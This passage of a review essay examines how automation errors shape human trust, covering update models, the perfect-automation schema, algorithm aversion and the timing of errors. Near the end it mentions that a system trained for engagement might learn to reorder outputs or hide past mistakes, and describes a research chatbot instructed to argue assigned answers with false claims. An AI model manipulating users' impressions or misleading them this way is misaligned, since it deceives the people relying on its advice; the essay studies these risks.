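This may not be pure outcome bias, because the participants' own choices determined the outcomes. They ended up wrong if they gave up a correct answer to follow the aid, and right if they ignored it. People who follow advice probably expect it to be correct, so an error surprises them more, and under the delta rule a bigger surprise causes a bigger drop in trust. An experimenter could remove this difference by looking only at people who followed wrong advice and randomly deciding whether the mistake cost them money.

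In a contrast effect, something a person has just seen, or sees at the same time, shifts their judgement of something else. For example, an average job candidate may look better after two weak ones. In the picture test, the contrast was with the participant's own first answer. Correct advice that led to a correct final answer raised trust by 1.9 points if the participant's first answer was wrong, compared with 1.2 points if it was right (p < 0.001).

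There are reasonable grounds for this, although Yang and colleagues count it as irrational. Trust includes an expectation that the aid will help, and advice that corrects a mistake helps more than advice that confirms what the person already thought. Participants may also have assumed that the pictures they found hard were hard for the aid too. If so, a correct recommendation on a pair they had got wrong would be better evidence of the aid's ability than one on an easy pair.

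Each effect had a counterpart that the data supported weakly or not at all. Yang and colleagues expected correct advice to earn more trust when the final answer was right than when it was wrong. The averages, 1.9 and 1.6, differed in that direction, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The researchers suggest that participants protected their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for a success. This is possible, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result and did not test it.

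They also expected wrong advice to reduce trust more when the participant had first been right, since the aid then compares badly with the person. Trust fell by 5.0 points in that case and by 4.2 points when the participant had first been wrong, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). Of these four predictions about outcomes and contrast, only the one about correct advice after a mistake has strong statistical support. The result for harmful errors would barely remain significant after correcting for four comparisons.

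### Three successes for one failure

Averaged over the rows of the table, correct advice raised trust by about 1.5 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 4.3. About three successes (4.3/1.5 = 2.9) therefore repaid one failure. If these steps were the same at every level of trust, an aid with reliability r would change trust on an average trial by

1.5 × r − 4.3 × (1 − r).

This is zero when r = 4.3/5.8, or about 74%. A more reliable aid would gain trust over time, and a less reliable one would lose it.

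The next table compares this rule's predictions with the actual ratings after the last trial. The predictions start every participant at 65 after the first trial, a figure chosen because it suits the group with the 70% aid, and then add the remaining 39 changes.

| Aid's reliability | Average change per trial | Predicted final trust | Actual final trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | −0.24 | 56 | 56.6 |
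| 80% | +0.34 | 78 | 73.8 |
| 90% | +0.92 | 101 | 81.6 |

The rule puts the groups in the right order, but the average rating it predicts for the 90% aid is above the top of the scale. A lower starting point would not help much, because it would make the prediction for the 70% aid too low.

Trust changes cannot stay the same size near the top of the scale, because a person whose rating is already 99 can gain only one more point. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, but participants with the 90% aid saw only about four failures each, so there was little data to test this. Constant changes also give implausible results over longer periods. Trust in an aid that is right 80% of the time would rise by 34 points every 100 trials, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time would reach zero after about 270 trials.

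Lee and Moray's equation does not have constant steps, since part of the previous rating fades on every trial, but it can also leave the scale. With perfect performance and no faults it settles at 11.4 out of 10. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, avoid the problem with a formula that cannot give a value outside the scale:

trust = S / (S + F).

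S and F are running totals that start at values reflecting the person's initial attitude. Each success adds a fixed weight to S, and each failure adds a fixed weight to F. If both weights are 1, this is the Bayesian formula with a fixed record from the ship experiments. Increases in trust get smaller as trust nears its maximum, and all changes in trust get smaller as the totals grow.

Guo and Yang tested the formula on an earlier experiment in which 39 people watched for threats with the help of four drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. They fitted the model to each person's first ten ratings and then gave it one new rating every ten trials. Its predictions were off by 7.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.1 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation that used only the drones' record of successes and failures. Some people fitted neither pattern. Four of the 39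 reported almost no trust throughout, and others' ratings kept swinging up and down.

After many trials with an aid of constant reliability, Guo and Yang's formula levels off at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f),

where w_s is the weight of a success and w_f the weight of a failure. With equal weights, trust ends up equal to reliability: 70, 80 and 90 for the three aids in the picture test. If a failure weighs 2.5 times as much as a success, a ratio that Guo and Yang use as an illustration, trust ends up at 48, 62 and 78. The actual ratings of 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 lie between these two sets. A ratio of 1.7 gives 58, 70 and 84, which is close for a rule with a single adjustable number, although trust may not have levelled off after only 40 trials.

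### Whether the asymmetry is a bias

Under this formula, a failure can move trust more than a success even if the person gives both the same weight. If someone thinks an aid is right 80% of the time, a success can raise that estimate by at most 20 points, while a failure can lower it by up to 80. An equal-weight Bayesian moves the estimate by the same fraction of the available distance in either case, so a failure lowers it four times as much as a success would raise it. The same holds for the delta rule. In general, the ratio of the loss to the gain is m / (1 − m), where m is the current estimate.

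At an estimate of 74%, this ratio is 2.9, the same as the ratio from Yang and colleagues' averages. The three final ratings average 71, which would give a ratio of 2.4. If trust ratings behaved like estimates of reliability, an unbiased person would therefore show most of the asymmetry found in the picture test. The ratio becomes extreme after a long run of successes, reaching 21 to 1 for the Bayesian who has seen 20 correct outputs and no errors.

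This is because a failure of a mostly correct aid is more informative than a success. Suppose a participant knows that the aid is right either 70% or 90% of the time and wants to work out which. A success is only about 1.3 times as likely with the better aid (0.9/0.7), while a failure is three times as likely with the worse one (0.3/0.1), so one failure counts as much as about 4.4 successes. The participants needed only about three successes to make up for a failure, so by this standard they were, if anything, too forgiving.

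Guo and Yang's analysis of the drone experiment is better evidence of a bias, because their formula accounts for how far trust is from each end of the scale. When they fitted it to each participant, failures generally still had more weight than successes. But this is evidence of a bias only if a trust rating can be read as a probability. A person who believes an aid is right 80% of the time may rate their trust at 60, perhaps because its errors are serious, and the fitted formula would then give extra weight to failures even if the person's belief was accurate. After each trial, the drone participants also rated how reliable they thought the drones were. Fitting the formula to those ratings would help separate an exaggerated estimate of the failure rate from a dislike of failures.

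Aids that are usually wrong would provide a clearer test. An unbiased person who thinks an aid is right less than 50% of the time should react more strongly to a success than to a failure. If the estimate is 30%, a success should move it more than twice as far as a failure. If failures still had the larger effect, the asymmetry could not be explained by failures being more informative. The picture test and the drone experiment used only aids that were right at least 70% of the time.

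Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues used an aid that started out much worse. Their participants identified the dominant colour in a display, with recommendations from an aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. *Most people don't trust automation*, a post about the study on a Dalhousie University blog, reports that trust kept falling throughout as reliability rose from 50% to 100%, even after the aid had stopped making errors. If trust always rose 1.5 points after a success and fell 4.3 points after a failure, it should have started to recover once the aid was right more than 74% of the time.

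A running estimate cannot explain this either, because it would rise after a series of successes. The post suggests that the participants learned early that their own judgement was better and stopped considering the recommendations. Later successes would then have had little effect, however much weight people give to the successes they notice.

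## Target detection and the weight of obvious errors

In the ship task and the picture test, students learned after every trial whether the aid had been right. Without such feedback, an operator will notice that an aid has missed a soldier in a photograph only if the operator sees the soldier. Obvious errors may also be easier to remember, so a few absurd mistakes might reduce trust in an aid more than many subtle ones would.

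### Soldiers in camouflage

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, compared how people use automated and human aids. Nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma each took part in one of three experiments. In the basic task, they viewed 200 slides of military terrain and judged whether each showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated or a human aid. Afterward, half of them learned how many errors the aid had made. The students then rated the aid's performance and chose whether to rely on it.

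The students tended to rely on themselves. They reported favouring automated aids over human ones, yet they were more likely to neglect the automated aids. Human factors researchers call such neglect disuse, which means failing to rely on an aid when doing so would bring better results. In a similar 1999 experiment, Moes and colleagues found that 67% of college students chose to ignore the aid.

Disuse can arise even when people remember the aid's performance accurately. In some of these tasks, the aid gave its answer only after the person had answered, so each disagreement was easy to see. Suppose a person is right on 80% of slides, the aid is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26% of the slides (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and the aid will be right about 69% of those times. But a person who has no feedback and assumes their own answers are correct will count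 every disagreement as the aid's error and estimate its reliability at 74%.

This would make people undervalue human and automated aids equally, so it cannot explain why the students neglected the automated ones more. It also does not apply to students who had learned the aid's total number of errors, because they had no need to remember or count anything. If they believed the figure and still preferred their own answers to those of a better aid, they must have had some other reason, such as wanting to be responsible for the result.

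### The expectation of perfect automation

Dzindolet and colleagues explained the difference between human and automated aids by a "perfect automation" schema, a set of expectations that machines will almost always be right but that people will make mistakes. A machine's error therefore stands out in memory, as the famous names did for Tversky and Kahneman's listeners. Someone who later judges the machine by the errors they remember will think it worse than it was.

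Three more experiments fit this account. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) again asked Cameron students to find a camouflaged soldier, this time on slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post. The students at first considered the automated aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err.

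High expectations alone do not explain why people would use a machine less than a person with the same record. Suppose someone initially estimates the machine's reliability at 95% and the person's at 80%, and updates both by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2. After one error by each, the machine's estimate falls 19 points to 76%, and the person's falls 16 points to 64%. As long as their records match and the same learning rate applies to both, the gap between the estimates can shrink but never reverse.

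The order can reverse if people hold their expectation of the machine less firmly than their expectation of the person. For example, a Bayesian might start with the equivalent of 1.9 successes and 0.1 failures for the machine, an estimate of 95%, and 40 successes and 10 failures for the person, an estimate of 80%. If each then gets 14 of 20 slides right, the estimate falls to 72% for the machine but only to 77% for the person. Such a difference in firmness would be reasonable, because most people have long experience of human advisers and little of a new detection program. It would produce the same reversal as a vivid memory of the machine's errors.

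Two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four, count against the idea that high expectations make people overreact to an aid's errors. The researchers told participants to expect an aid that was right 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, but it was right 75% of the time for everyone. After the first day, the estimates of those who had expected 90% did not differ from the aid's actual reliability, whereas overreaction to its errors would have made them too low. Those who had expected 60% continued to underestimate the aid. The groups differed little in how much they used it. However, people who expect 90% reliability still expect some errors, and someone who expects perfection may react differently to the first one.

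Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research has contradicted the earlier evidence for the schema. The comparison is difficult partly because "a human" is a vague standard. People might trust a machine more than a novice and less than an expert, so Rieger and colleagues labelled the source of advice in a simulated X-ray task as a novice, an expert or artificial intelligence. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) treated the schema as a trait that varies from person to person. Such variation could help explain why, in the picture test, some participants barely lowered their trust after an error and others lowered it a great deal.

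### Errors on easy targets

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested whether people lose more trust in an automated aid when it fails at something they could easily have done themselves. Participants searched for targets with the aid's help. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it made either misses or false alarms, either only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones.

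In both experiments, participants whose aid made easy errors trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. In the first experiment this was the wrong response, because the aid that missed easy targets missed none of the difficult ones, where participants most needed help.

One possible reason easy errors reduce trust more is that they seem absurd, so people may recall them the next time the aid gives advice. But easy errors are also easier to detect. Suppose two aids each miss ten targets in 100 trials, but one misses only easy targets and the other only difficult ones. An operator without feedback might notice all ten easy misses but only two of the difficult ones, and so estimate that the first aid is 90% reliable and the second 98%. The operator would trust the first aid less, but the estimate for that aid is accurate, and the mistake is trusting the second aid too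 much.

Missing an easy target can also be sound evidence that an aid is poor. Suppose a good aid misses 1% of easy targets and 30% of difficult ones, while a poor aid misses 20% and 50%. The operator starts out 80% confident that the aid is good. The table shows how confident the operator should be after a single miss.

| | Chance that the aid is good | Expected success on difficult targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
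| Before any miss | 80% | 66% |
| After missing a difficult target | 71% | 64% |
| After missing an easy target | 17% | 53% |

The poor aid is 20 times as likely as the better aid to miss an easy target, but less than twice as likely to miss a difficult one. Even without any bias in memory, an operator who reasons this way will rely less on the aid for difficult targets, although it has not yet missed one.

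The argument depends on whether the same targets are hard for people and machines. A person who misses an obvious target will probably miss a hidden one too. But a program that looks for differences in contrast might miss a soldier in plain view and find one whom no person could see. Missing an easy target would then be weak evidence of how the program performs on difficult ones. The aid in the first experiment was unusual in this way, but participants had no particular reason to expect it.

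A contrast effect may add to the loss. *In Automation We Trust* (2020) cites research in which people judged a system more harshly for a wrong recommendation if they could do the task themselves, which is nearly always the case when the error is an easy one. In the picture test, however, the corresponding difference was small and not statistically significant.

Dzindolet and colleagues and Madhavan and colleagues measured trust, perceived performance, agreement and reliance, but not which errors participants remembered, so their experiments cannot separate availability from the other explanations. A better test would give participants feedback on every trial, so that they learned of easy and difficult errors alike, and would later show them the slides again and ask which ones the aid had got wrong. The experimenter could also tell half of the participants that the aid detects heat, so camouflage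 does not make targets harder for it to find. If easy errors still damaged trust more than difficult ones in that group, their value as evidence could not fully explain the effect.

People also extend distrust from one machine to another. In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) asked participants to monitor two drones flying to a goal while managing an automated collision avoidance aid. Participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other was unreliable. One drone's failure is evidence about the other if both run the same software, but if they are independent, the loss of trust is a mistake, similar to the loss on difficult targets in the first experiment by Madhavan and colleagues.

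### Misses, false alarms and salience

False alarms are often more salient than misses, meaning that they attract more attention, because an alarm interrupts people and they find nothing wrong, while a miss gives no signal. This makes it difficult to compare the two kinds of error. If false alarms damage trust more, people may mind them more or may just notice more of them.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made misses and false alarms equally salient. Sixty-eight participants monitored drones with a collision avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount with both unreliable aids. Madhavan and colleagues had also found that misses and false alarms had similar effects. If false alarms reduced trust more than misses in other experiments, it could therefore be because the false alarms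 were more salient.

The participants nevertheless used the two aids differently. In research on warning systems, compliance means acting when the aid gives an alarm, and reliance, in its narrow sense, means taking no action while the aid is silent. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the one prone to false alarms. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) had already linked false alarms to compliance and misses to reliance in two experiments where people flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. Salience could have caused the difference in those experiments, but Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern when salience was equal.

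This pattern is sensible. Imagine 100 encounters between drones, 50 of them dangerous, and two aids that are each right 80% of the time.

| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct alarms | 50 | 30 |
| False alarms | 20 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 30 | 50 |
| Misses | 0 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 71% | 100% |
| Share of silences that are correct | 100% | 71% |

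An operator should always act when the second aid sounds an alarm and can always safely do nothing when the first is silent, even though the two aids deserve the same overall rating. A single trust score does not show this difference, because it can fall by the same amount in two groups that have correctly learned opposite lessons about when to use the aid.

The salience of errors may also distort estimates of reliability. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability*, published in *Human Factors* in March 2026, describes an experiment that varied how much experience people had with a decision support system and how salient its errors were. The paper separates the calibration of these estimates from their sensitivity, which is much the same as what Lee and See call resolution.

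A simple formula illustrates why the distinction matters. If r is the aid's reliability and v is the number of errors a person counts for each error the aid makes, the person's estimate will tend towards

1 − v × (1 − r).

Someone who notices half of an aid's errors has a v of 0.5. They will judge an aid that is right 80% of the time to be right 90% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time to be right 95%. These estimates are sensitive because they rank the aids correctly, but both are too high. If striking errors come to mind so readily that the person overcounts errors by half, v is 1.5, and the estimates are 70% and 85%. More exposure reduces the influence of chance on the estimates, but it does not correct either bias unless it also changes v.

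An operator may both overlook most subtle errors and overestimate the number of obvious ones, and their estimate of the total could still be correct by accident. Experimenters can detect this only if they ask about each kind of error separately.

### Explaining why an aid errs

*The role of trust in automation reliance* reports that, in the 2003 experiments, explaining why the aid might err increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted. Explanations therefore reduced disuse without necessarily improving calibration.

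A person who knows why an aid made an error may find the error less surprising and so less memorable. Alternatively, they may remember it just as well but no longer take it as a sign that the aid is generally poor. A recall test would help to decide between these possibilities, because people given an explanation should remember fewer errors only if the first is correct.

The content of an explanation should matter a great deal. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 slides, and all ten errors are among the 20 slides with heavy shadow. Someone who learns this can check the shadowed slides, where the aid is right only half the time, and accept its answers on the rest, where it is always right. Learning only that shadows sometimes cause errors makes the errors easier to excuse but is much less help in deciding when to check.

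The cause of an error also affects what it implies about later outputs. A weather forecast may be wrong because the atmosphere is hard to predict or because the program miscalculated. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) compared these two kinds of error in two experiments with 208 and 163 participants. People have better reason to expect miscalculations to recur under all conditions, while errors caused by an unpredictable atmosphere should become rarer when conditions are calmer.

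Learning about a system's weaknesses can also reduce use. In an experiment with 234 people, researchers had participants debug an AI system, hoping that a critical look at its performance would teach them when to rely on it. Debugging reduced reliance overall and did not make it more appropriate. The researchers suggested that seeing the system's weaknesses early may have caused this. Unlike debugging, which draws attention to failures, the explanation given to the Cameron students gave them a reason to discount the failures they saw.

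### Forecasting algorithms

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied the same problem with forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students. In five experiments, participants saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, although it was the better forecaster.

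Even participants who had seen the algorithm outperform the person became less likely to choose it. They provide the clearest evidence of a mistake, because someone who sees only the algorithm's errors learns nothing about the person's accuracy and could reasonably shift towards the person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. This reluctance to use algorithms is known as algorithm aversion, and *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) lists it among the findings of controlled studies of decision support.

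Unlike a judgment about whether a slide shows a soldier, a forecast is almost never exactly right. People who watch a forecasting algorithm for long will see many errors, most of them small, and must judge whether a person's would be larger. A few large errors may dominate this comparison because they are memorable. But participants may also have believed that a person would learn from a bad forecast while a formula would repeat the error. That belief could lead them to choose the person even if they remembered every forecast accurately.

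The aversion depends on how people can use the algorithm. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) in which people were less averse to an algorithm if they could influence its decisions, even in very limited ways. Because this influence does not change what people have seen or remember of the algorithm's errors, memory of those errors cannot fully determine whether they use it. *Computer Says No* also reports that people are especially averse to a system when they do not know how it works, and become less averse as they learn more about it.

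Some workers respond to errors more selectively. *Computer Says No* describes another study in which an algorithm's recommendations influenced workers, but they showed neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion and made reasonable choices about which of its erroneous classifications to overrule. Professional experience does not guarantee this result, since *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* cites some studies in which experienced decision makers were less inclined to follow algorithmic suggestions and relied more on their own thinking. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether they or the algorithm would be more accurate in the case at hand.

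## Image classifiers and the timing of errors

How much an error damages trust may also depend on when it occurs. Late errors should matter more if people keep a running estimate, as in the ship task, but early errors should matter more if people anchor on a first impression. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) compared early and late errors using a simulated classifier that made at most one mistake per person.

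### One false alarm in 14 images

Freel and colleagues recruited 364 people online and asked them to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social-media moderators protecting teenagers from harmful posts. Participants saw 14 images with the classifier's labels, said whether they agreed with each label, and then learned the correct one. The classifier either got every image right or raised one false alarm, labelling something harmless as a threat. The false alarm was either severe or minor, and it came on the first image, on the last or at a random point in between. A separate group of 117 people had judged the severity of the candidate images beforehand. The two settings, two levels of severity and four timings (counting no false alarm as one) made 16 groups of about 23 people.

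After the last image, participants filled in a trust questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings over both settings.

| | Error on first image | Error at random point | Error on last image | No error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.01 | 3.33 |

Freel and colleagues conclude that severe errors late in an interaction damage trust most, particularly when the stakes are high. They attribute this to recency bias and to the lack of later successes to repair the damage.

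Minor errors had almost no effect on trust, whenever they occurred. The program's feedback may have contributed to this. In an example published by Freel and colleagues, the participant reads that the mistake is "a very minor misclassification". If every participant with a minor error read something similar, the experiment partly measured their response to being told that the error was minor.

The overall gap between early and late errors is only 0.10 points. Given how much the ratings varied, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The two groups that saw no error differ by more, 0.14 points, although severity cannot have affected them.

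For severe errors alone, the gap is 0.26 points, but Freel and colleagues do not report a direct test of it. All their significant contrasts come from the military setting, where participants who saw a severe error on the last image gave ratings 0.74 to 0.91 points lower than those who saw a minor error or none. These contrasts cannot isolate the effect of timing, because the groups also differ in whether they saw an error or how severe it was. If the groups were equal in size, the averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference between early and late severe errors, before correction for multiple comparisons.

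The evidence that timing matters more for severe errors than for minor ones is also weaker than it appears. The interaction was significant across all the groups (p = 0.005), but about half of it came from the difference between the two groups without errors. When Freel and colleagues left those groups out, the p-value rose to 0.08.

### An effect size that does not match its test

For the effect of severity, Freel and colleagues report F(1, 348) = 4.28 and a partial eta squared of 0.04. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in trust that a factor explains, once the variation due to the other factors has been set aside. The F value gives

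4.28 / (4.28 + 348) = 0.012,

or about 1% of the variation instead of 4%.

The F value may be the mistaken figure. With equal groups, the averages in the table imply an effect of about 4% and an F of about 13. The statistical software may have compared severe and minor errors at only one timing and one setting, which can happen when an analysis treats one group as the baseline. The reported sum of squares for the intercept, 194.6, supports this explanation, because a single group of 23 people with an average rating of 2.9 would produce about 193, while all 364 participants would produce about 3,600.

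If this is right, the reported effect of timing (p < 0.001) also applies to only one setting and one level of severity. That would explain why Freel and colleagues found a significant effect of timing among people who had seen an error (p = 0.047), although the averages of 3.11, 3.16 and 3.01 imply a p-value of about 0.24. A corrected analysis would probably strengthen the evidence on severity and weaken the evidence on timing.

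### One rating at the end

The differences are much smaller than a running estimate would predict. Suppose a person's estimate starts at 0.75 and has a learning rate of 0.2. If only the first of 14 outputs is wrong, the estimate ends at 0.98, and if only the last is wrong, it ends at 0.79. On a scale from 1 to 5, that gap is about 0.76 points, nearly three times the difference observed for severe errors. Someone who gave all 14 outputs equal weight would show no gap. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire also covered whether the classifier was risky to use and whether it would act in the participant's interest, and one error may barely change those answers.

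Participants rated their trust only once, so the ratings cannot show whether an early error reduced trust only slightly or reduced it more until later successes restored it. Some comments suggest that trust recovered. One participant whose classifier got the first image wrong wrote that "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Another dismissed the later successes because the classifier had already shown it could make substantial mistakes.

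Freel and colleagues also did not test what participants remembered, so availability remains only one possible explanation.

### Errors spread over an hour

In his doctoral thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) varied the timing of errors over a much longer session. In his second experiment, 120 people, half aged 18 to 24 and half 65 to 75, operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. A warning system alerted them to deer in their path, and they also had to keep a drifting square inside a box. They could see outside only while holding down the space bar, so Sanchez could count how often they checked the system. They got immediate feedback on collisions and unnecessary manoeuvres.

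The system made 11 errors in 240 events, a reliability of 95.4%. The errors were spread throughout the hour for some participants, while for others they were all in the first half or all in the second. Ten of the 11 were the same kind, either false alarms or misses.

Participants whose errors all came in the second half gave lower trust ratings and reliability estimates than the other two groups. Timing accounted for about 30% of the variation in trust and 15% of the variation in estimated reliability, far more than any effect in the image experiment. Sanchez attributes this to how recent the errors were.

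Participants who saw errors only in the second half trusted the system less than those who saw errors throughout, although the last error came at minute 58 for both groups. How recently the last error occurred therefore cannot explain the difference. The second-half group had seen 11 errors in the last half hour, presumably about twice as many as the other group. Sanchez also suggests that half an hour without errors raised the second-half group's expectations, which the sudden failures disappointed.

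Some loss of trust was justified for participants with late errors, because the system's reliability fell from 100% in the first half to 91% in the second. A single mistake on the last of 14 images is much weaker evidence that reliability has changed.

Late errors lowered both trust and estimates of reliability among older participants. Among younger participants, late errors lowered trust, but estimates of reliability did not differ significantly with the timing of errors. This is evidence against availability as a full explanation, because if late errors had lowered trust by being easier to recall, they should have lowered the younger participants' estimates too.

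Participants relied on the system least when errors occurred throughout the hour, even though those with late errors trusted it least. This difference is partly due to how trust and reliance were measured. Participants rated their trust at the end, but reliance was measured by counting checks over the whole hour. For participants with late errors, that hour included 30 minutes in which the system worked perfectly.

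### Robots that fail early or late

In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues measured trust during and after a session. Their 53 participants watched six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The robot succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. Everyone saw the same videos, but some saw the failures first, some in the middle and some last.

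Participants rated the robot's competence after each video on a scale from 1 to 7. They then played a short memory game and rated the robot again. The table shows their competence ratings and their scores on a longer trust scale.

| Position of the failures | Average competence rating during the session | Competence rating afterwards | Trust afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
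| Middle | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.65 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.59 |

Ratings during the session did not differ significantly between the groups, but ratings given afterwards were much lower when the robot had failed last. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people judge a whole session too heavily by its end, because each group's later ratings can be compared with its own earlier ones. Failures at the start showed no sign of doing more damage than failures in the middle.

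A student conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance reports a similar result for AI advice. Participants rated the system as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, but gave its advice about the same weight in both cases. According to the abstract, most participants may not have noticed the errors. That would explain the similar reliance but make the difference in trust harder to explain.

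Other researchers have found that early errors reduce trust more than later ones. Freel and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Rossi and colleagues on robots in an emergency scenario, in which severe errors affected trust more at the beginning than at the end. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* summarises work led by Antino Kim, who is at the same university as Freel and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion. Kim found that users were more likely to lose trust after early errors, even if the AI was accurate afterwards, and generally forgave later ones.

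### First impressions of an aid

In earlier work on anchoring, early errors played a larger role. Nourani and colleagues (2021) asked people to check whether cooks in videos were following kitchen rules, using a system that recognised activities. People who saw the system's strengths first relied on it too readily and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do. In another experiment, people used a decision aid to look for a suitable house over several sessions. Its advice was accurate in some sessions and inaccurate in others. Trust developed slowly, and first impressions had a strong influence.

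In a 2018 study by Xu and Howard, cited by Luebbers and colleagues, people's first impressions of a robot still affected their trust in its advice after they had seen it malfunction.

*Judging robot ability* describes six studies in which 2,660 people in total played a competitive game with a robot. The researchers measured explicit impressions of the robot's competence and implicit ones, which people may not be aware of. Rare, odd behaviour affected explicit impressions, but unexpected behaviour affected implicit ones only if it was moderately common. People who had formed a strong first impression also showed a positivity bias when they revised their explicit judgements. One strange error may therefore change a person's answers on a trust questionnaire but have little effect on their implicit impression.

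In Garnefeld and Steinhoff's study of imaginary hotel stays, which Luebbers and colleagues cite, good experiences affected satisfaction most when they came early, and bad ones when they came late. A decision aid that starts well and ends badly could therefore gain trust early and still lose a great deal of it at the end.

### What could decide between primacy and recency

The timing of a trust measurement affects the result, but does not determine whether early or late events will have more influence. In the robot videos, people who made a single judgement at the end gave too much weight to the last events. Luebbers and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which people watched an ultimate Frisbee player demonstrate skills in rising or falling order of ability. The first skills had more influence when people judged the player only at the end, but not when they judged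 each skill in turn.

A rating taken just after a late error also doesn't separate two possible causes of lower trust. Participants see 13 successes after an error on the first of 14 images, but none after an error on the last. Trust may be lower after the late error because the error is fresh in memory, or because no successes have followed to restore trust. Freel and colleagues cite *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) in support of the second explanation.

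An experimenter could separate these causes by adding a group to the delay test for availability described earlier. After a late error, this group would see more correct outputs instead of doing an unrelated task. If the correct outputs raised trust and the unrelated task did not, people would be responding to new evidence. Luebbers and colleagues had all their participants play the memory game before the final rating, so they cannot tell whether the delay weakened the effect of late failures.

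Successes can repair trust only if people notice them. Freel and colleagues revealed the correct label after every image, so participants could easily see when the classifier had become accurate again. When people cannot judge whether an AI system is right, their trust may stay low even after the system improves. People who ignore an aid after a bad start, as participants in the colour task may have done, also miss its later successes. Early errors could therefore do lasting damage to trust in everyday use, even if they matter little in an experiment where everyone has to watch to the end.

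Session length should also affect the result. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2, the first of five outputs has 8% of the weight in the final estimate, while the first of 14 has only 1%. If an early error still lowered trust after people had seen and checked 100 correct outputs, the explanation could be anchoring but not a running estimate.

### Designing interactions to end well

Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit recency by moving a system's accurate answers to the end, adding a confident summary or hiding earlier mistakes. A system trained to maximise engagement might learn to do the same without anyone intending it. Freel and colleagues recommend showing outputs in chronological order, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and checking that summaries include past errors. They present these risks as hypotheses because they did not test whether reordering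 outputs misleads people.

Luebbers and colleagues propose that a similar technique could be useful. A robot could schedule risky tasks away from the beginning and end of an interaction, or keep working after a failure so that the person does not leave with a bad impression. If someone relied on the robot too much, it could instead make likely failures more prominent. Whether such ordering improves calibration depends on whether the person initially trusted the robot too little or too much.

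The current evidence does not show that a good ending makes people trust a system too much. In the robot experiment, participants who saw the failures first rated the robot 3.46 on average during the session and 3.44 afterwards, so the good ending did not inflate their judgement. Only a bad ending moved the later rating far from the earlier ones. In the image experiment, participants who saw a severe error followed by 13 correct labels still rated the system 2.98 on average, compared with 3.40 in the corresponding group with no error.

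## Chatbot advisers with and without feedback

Unlike participants in the ship and image tasks, people who ask a chatbot a question seldom find out whether the answer was right. They usually ask about something they don't know, so they cannot easily spot an error, and the results of following advice on diet or investments may take years to appear. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much this missing feedback matters.

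### Five questions and an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They got about half of the questions right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again.

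The adviser was a chatbot running on GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. For each question, the researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. The students knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

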